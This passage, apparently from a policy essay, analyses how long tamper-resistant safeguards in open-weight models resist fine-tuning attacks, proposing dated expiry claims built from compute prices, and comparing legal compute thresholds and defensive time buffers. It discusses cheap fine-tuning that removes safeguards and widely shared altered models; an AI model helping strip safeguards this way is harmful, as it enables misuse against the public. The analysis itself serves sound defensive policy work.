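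The curves in TamperTest end at 500 steps, or 8.2 million tokens. Processing that many tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model costs less than a dollar on an H100 at October 2026 prices, so the curves don't show what happens when an attacker spends $10.

### The parts of a dated claim

To calculate an expiry date, a reader needs the amount of training in tokens and FLOP, the size of the model, the price of suitable hardware on a stated day, and an attacker's budget. Blaze and colleagues gave a separate key length for each budget, and a developer could likewise give a separate expiry date for each.

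The annual decline factor should cover only the price of computing. If a developer also included a guess about better attacks, readers couldn't tell which part of a wrong forecast had failed. The factor should also come with a range. The highest factor in the range gives the earliest date, which is the sensible one to print as the expiry date.

The next table rewrites the *Deep Ignorance* claim in this form. It is an illustration, and O'Brien and colleagues have made no such claim.

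| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguard | 6.9 billion parameters, filtered training data |
| Attacks covered | Fine-tuning on text about the blocked subject, with and without LoRA |
| Attacks not covered | Passages supplied in the prompt, direct manipulation of activations, methods published since the test |
| Result | The filtered model still scored below the unfiltered one when the attack ended |
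| Amount of training | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens, 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Hardware and price | H100 at 40% utilisation, $2.74 to $3.53 an hour in October 2026 |
| Computing cost of the tested attack | $24 to $31, without text, labour or failed attempts |
| Annual decline factor | 1.26, with a range of 0.74 to 1.49 |
| Attacker's budget | $10 for computing |
| Expiry date | December 2028 |
| Test again early if | An attack succeeds with less training, someone shares suitable text or an altered copy of the model, or rents fall by more than a third in a year |

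The date comes from the lifetime formula, with the lower cost of $24 and the highest factor in the range:

ln(24 / 10) / ln(1.49) = 2.2 years

At a factor of 1.26, the attacker would stay within the tested range until mid-2030. If rents kept rising as they did in 2026, a $10 budget would never reach the end of that range. At the highest factor, an attacker with $20 would exceed the range in about five and a half months.

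Here, a durability claim expires when an attacker can afford more training than anyone has tested. The safeguard may still hold after that point. It may also fail earlier if the attacker uses a method that the test didn't cover.

A $10 attacker is absurd, of course, but that is the sort of budget the test covers. For an attacker with $10,000 to spend on computing, the claim has no remaining life. A developer who wanted to cover this attacker until October 2029 would have to test about $33,000 worth of training at today's prices, since

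$10,000 × 1.49³ ≈ $33,000

That would be between 325 and 420 billion tokens, or 59% to 76% of the model's original training. An attacker who could afford that much could almost afford to train a new model. For a model this small, longer tests can't show that computing costs would stop an attacker with $10,000 for three years. The developer would have to argue that good enough text will stay scarce or expensive, and there is no price index for such text.

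One of the events that call for a new test may already have happened. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reported a few-hundred-step result for a filtered model, so a developer who published the illustrative claim today would have to mention that result and repeat the test with the researchers' method.

Developers could abuse this format by assuming a slow decline factor or an attacker with a very small budget. An expiry date can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports, especially when a twofold error in utilisation would move it by almost two years. But because the claim lists its inputs, anyone can replace a doubtful one and recalculate the date, which they couldn't do if the developer reported only a number of steps.

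The developer also has to put the claim where people will see updates to it. The model's download page is a reasonable place, since its owner can edit it after release. Copies of the model elsewhere may keep the old text, so the claim itself should include the test date and expiry date.

### Fixed numbers in law

Legislators have mostly used fixed amounts of computing to decide when someone who fine-tunes a model should take on a developer's duties. These thresholds go out of date for the same reasons as step counts.

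California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

Because the bill required both thresholds to be met, price changes would have affected which one was harder to reach. At October 2026 prices, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $58 million to $74 million on H100s at 40% utilisation, so anyone who reached the FLOP threshold would also pass the dollar one. If costs fell by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same amount of computing would fall below the $10 million threshold in four and a half to five years. After that, the dollar threshold would be harder to reach, and the amount of fine-tuning allowed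 below it would grow every year.

From January 2027, the bill would have let California's Government Operations Agency set new FLOP thresholds by regulation. The dollar amounts would have been adjusted only for inflation, so they would have risen even as each dollar bought more computing.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act use a ratio instead. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. If that person can't find out or estimate the original amount, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

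A ratio doesn't go out of date when computing gets cheaper, because a fine-tuning run that uses 1% of the original computation will still use 1% in ten years. The fixed fallback values do, but the Commission can revise its guidelines, and the Act lets it amend the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

These numbers determine who has to write documentation, assess risks or answer to a regulator, but they don't measure how much fine-tuning is safe. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over versions that others fine-tuned with less computing than the threshold, so it didn't treat small changes as harmless.

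Tampering usually takes far less computation than either rule's threshold. The 10,000-step attack on a filtered model would have to be about 2.4 million times as large to reach SB 1047's threshold. It used about 0.06% of the model's original training computation, while the Commission's threshold is 33%. The *Deep Ignorance* models are too small for either rule to cover, but the proportions would be similar for a larger model if the attack grew in step with the original training. A developer therefore can't use a legal threshold as the attacker's budget in a durability claim, or treat fine-tuning below it as harmless.

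## What is a barrier worth if it lasts only for a time?

A temporary barrier is worth having if people use the time to build other defences, such as disease monitoring or more secure computer networks. The cost of computing currently gives them almost no extra time, because the attacks that researchers have tested cost tens of dollars at most. Defenders get more warning from the lag of a few months between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models of the same capability.

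### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as training gets cheaper. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations an investment buys, and algorithms determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(investment))

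Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the faster of the two rates in the Forum post. A company with $1 million can afford it after 3.2 years and a person with $10,000 after 6.4 years. By then, $100 million buys training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so the leading developers are still far ahead. They have also tended to raise their spending, which widens the gap. Smaller developers catch up mainly where extra performance stops being useful.

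Publishing the weights gives the person with $10,000 the model on release day instead of 6.4 years later, leaving the safeguard as the only barrier. In this example, even a perfect safeguard on a model released at the start would delay that person by at most 6.4 years, because after that they could train a model without it.

### Using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train power-grid and water-system operators to deal with AI-assisted hacking, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as rough examples and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity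 or biosecurity.

She directs her argument at people who want to keep dangerous capabilities contained indefinitely. Because a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, she thinks governments would have to watch ever smaller computers and ever more people, and would still fail. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A safeguard in a model's weights has the same weakness, since one person who removes it can share the altered file with everyone else.

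Toner still supports delaying open releases for a limited time, because the buffer gets longer if a capability spreads later. It also gets longer if developers recognise the capability earlier, so she favours testing new models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known pathogens.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide protective measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted attacks on a power grid, avoidance could include international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence could mean using AI to find and fix security flaws, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Unlike a model's safeguards,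 most of these measures would also help against attackers who use a different model or no AI at all.

Defensive work can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Neither they nor Toner estimates how long any particular defence against AI misuse would take, so the three-year target in the earlier calculations is an assumption about how much time defenders need.

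If defenders start work as soon as a closed model shows the capability, the time they have is

time to prepare = lag of open-weight models + barrier lifetime

Suppose the lag is four months and the defences take three years. Without a safeguard, the public is exposed for 32 months. A barrier that lasts one year shortens this to 20 months. If nobody builds the defences, the barrier only postpones the harm by a year, which is still worth something, but much less.

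Overestimating a barrier can do damage. A health ministry that takes "withstood 10,000 steps" to mean three years of protection may schedule its work for the third year. If an attack succeeds in the first month, it is worse off than if it had ignored the safeguard and started at once. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread more capable, or that AI could advance too quickly for any buffer to be long enough.

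### Does a small cost stop anyone?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that tampering with a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The 10,000-step attack on a filtered model takes hours rather than minutes, but its computing also costs tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter, and whether finding suitable text is a serious obstacle for attackers.

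Raising the cost of fine-tuning to $10,000 would stop many individuals but not a group with $1 million. Even a perfect safeguard might not stop such a group for long, because the group could retrain the model once that became cheap enough. If training a model like Evo 2 costs $10 million today, the cost will reach $1 million in 1.6 years if it falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, or in 6.8 years if it falls by a factor of 1.4. A delay of that length could be very useful to defenders. But these estimates assume a perfect safeguard on an expensive model, and a government that wanted the capability could pay the $10 million immediately.

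For some kinds of harm, computing is also a small part of the total cost. Imagine someone who needs $100,000 for a laboratory, materials and staff, and $30 for computing (both invented figures). If computing makes up a share s of the total and a better safeguard multiplies its cost by m, the total is multiplied by

1 + s × (m − 1)

Making tampering 100 times as expensive would raise this person's total cost by only 3%, and 1,000 times as expensive would raise it by 30%. Anyone who has already found $100,000 can probably find another $3,000. This objection is weaker for fraud or hacking, which need no laboratory, so computing could be a large part of the total cost.

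The best reply is that small obstacles stop people who aren't committed. Someone who asks a dangerous question out of anger or curiosity, and gets a refusal, may not want to rent a processor and repair a training program, even if the whole job costs $5. This seems likely, and the effort probably puts off more of these people than the price does. But nobody seems to have measured how many would-be misusers give up when tampering costs $5, $30 or $200, so a developer can't say how many people another $100 would stop.

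The limited evidence suggests that many casual users never pay for fine-tuning, because they can find and download a model that someone else has altered. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A small cost is therefore more likely to deter casual users when nobody has shared an altered copy. That period may last longer for filtered models, because undoing the filtering requires specialist text.

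### Does a barrier only have to outlast the model?

A developer might argue that a safeguard needs to hold only until the model is obsolete, since few people will bother to tamper with a 2026 model in 2030 if much better ones are free.

Models do fall behind quickly. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with.

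The gap between open-weight and closed models has widened slightly from its January 2023 to October 2025 average of three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even four months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months. All of these figures describe general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

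However, a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen can still do so when 20 other models are better. Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, which concern the most advanced models at any time, and fixed-capability targets, which concern a particular ability. Biological and cyber misuse belong to the second group, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

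Some people reply that defenders can use newer models against attackers who use older ones. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, as one part of a wider effort. In cybersecurity, defenders might use a better model to find a flaw and fix it before attackers can exploit it with a weaker one. Biology may be less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker model. An old model becomes less dangerous once people have built and installed the defence, which could be years after a better model appears.

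Other models can make a safeguard pointless, though, without making the capability any less dangerous. If an equally capable model is available without a comparable safeguard, an attacker will simply use that one. A safeguard therefore has a useful life of

the shorter of the barrier lifetime and the time until an equally capable unprotected model is available

A safeguard may add no delay if an equally capable model without it is already available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, released ten weeks earlier, scores 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-related data filtering or tamper-resistant training in R1's technical report. For someone who wanted general ability at that level, even a perfect safeguard on gpt-oss-120b would probably have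 added no delay. The safeguard could still have helped if gpt-oss-120b was better than R1 at the particular dangerous task, an ability the index doesn't measure.

A barrier therefore delays the spread of a capability only if every developer who releases a comparably capable model uses one, and few seem to. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in only a few sentences, and the documentation for one, gpt-oss, reported tests of tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have used methods they didn't report, but an attacker looking for an unprotected model probably has many to choose from.

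### What official and expert bodies ask for

No official or expert body appears to have said how many years a safeguard on an open-weight model must last. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, ranging from training data to tracing altered copies, but none concerns this question. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", but they don't specify for whom or for how long. They note that researchers measure attacks in several ways, including tokens, steps, computing and effort.

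One of their proposals, staged deployment, would give defenders time without relying on a safeguard in the weights. A developer could first offer the model to a small group, or let users run part of it while the rest stays on the developer's servers, and publish all the weights later. The developer can extend this delay if testers find a problem. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release to give defenders time. None of the developers' reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned staged deployment.

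Four of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. According to the paper, the institute's 2025 publication on open-weight models covers the same five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged deployment and tracing models after release. Both favour combining several measures over relying on one.

Neither the *International AI Safety Report 2026* nor the *Singapore Consensus* seems to set a minimum lifetime for safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. They also agree to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the model's risks would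 no longer hold. Cheaper fine-tuning could be one of those conditions, so a developer could include an expiry date in this part of its report, though the code doesn't require one.
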